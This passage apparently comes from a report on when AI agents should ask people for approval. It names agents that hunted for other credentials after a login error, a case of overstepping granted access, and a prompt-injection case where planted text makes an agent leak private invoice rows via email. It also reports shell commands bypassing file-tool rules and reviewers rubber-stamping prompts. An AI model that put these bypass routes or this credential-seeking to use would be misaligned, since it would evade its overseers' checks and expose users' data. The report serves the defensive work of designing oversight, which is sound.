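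### Why shell commands don't suit such rules

An exchange tool has typed arguments, such as an order number, a new item and a payment method. Each has one meaning, which LeanGuard can look up before the tool runs. But a shell command can run code that doesn't appear in the command, so LeanGuard would have to analyze every program the command starts.

LeanGuard denies a call if it can't determine the call's effect. On DTap it denied 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 shell commands. These denials account for little of the drop in completed file tasks. Of the 95 tasks that agents completed only without LeanGuard, 85 first failed because the agent had no authority to write, and five because LeanGuard couldn't determine a call's effect. If a company granted write access, LeanGuard would still deny shell commands whose effects it couldn't determine.

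Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 77 involved shell commands that bypassed the rules for the agent's file tools, and 52 involved a filter that checked a command's wording but not its effect. A sandbox therefore suits a coding agent better than a policy on individual commands, because it limits the effects directly.

### What a person can see in one call

A person approving a single payment can check the amount and the recipient, but this kind of check can miss a data leak. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to email the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all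 look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains invoice details the user wanted to keep private.

The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the call | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
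| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers did better with more information but took about twice as long, and even on the best screen they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. The last screen's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers made seven wrong approvals out of 30 with each of those two screens.

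Software did better at tracing where a file came from. Hossain and colleagues used the program behind the fourth screen to block calls without a reviewer. They tested it on two agents, each running a small model and facing 120 attacks. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. The program worked because it recorded every step. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

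### Approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

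An automated check, in which another model reviews each call, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that check the default. The testers may also have been less careful than real users because they had no projects of their own to protect. The automated check isn't reliable enough to use alone either. In the March tests it missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

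Code reviewers show a similar but weaker trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of the change.

People did better in a short session with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling and 35% allowed it to read private messages, but 88% let it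 phone the airport.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Writing their own rules gave participants fewer prompts, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about.

### Which actions merit confirmation?

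Confirmation is most useful when it is rare and the person has information the software lacks. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners were most reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

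In customer support, the customer should confirm a new delivery address or the cancellation of her own order, but a staff member should decide any refund that the fixed rules don't cover. Staff should also approve any email that sends customer records to an unfamiliar address, and the approval request should list those records.

A coding agent doesn't need approval for each edit in a project under version control, because the developer can review all the changes together and reverse them. Approval is more valuable before the agent deletes data, changes a live system, publishes software, sends code to a new destination or uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

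Developers may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to single commands. In Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Many who rejected plans may have wanted a different technical approach, so the gap doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

In healthcare, a clinician should confirm new orders, diagnoses and changes to the medication list. For a change like the one in the methotrexate example, the prompt should show the old dose, the new dose and the source, because a clinician could easily approve a general request to save the list without noticing the change. The agent shouldn't need approval to read a record for a permitted purpose, because clinicians would see so many prompts that they would stop reading them.

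In HR, a recruiter should confirm each rejection or shortlisting after looking at the résumé as it appears on the page. An employee should confirm a new bank account for their pay through a separate channel. The hardest case is the overview of long absences that an HR specialist wants to share with managers. The specialist can judge whether to approve it only if the approval prompt shows that the text draws on the medical data field.
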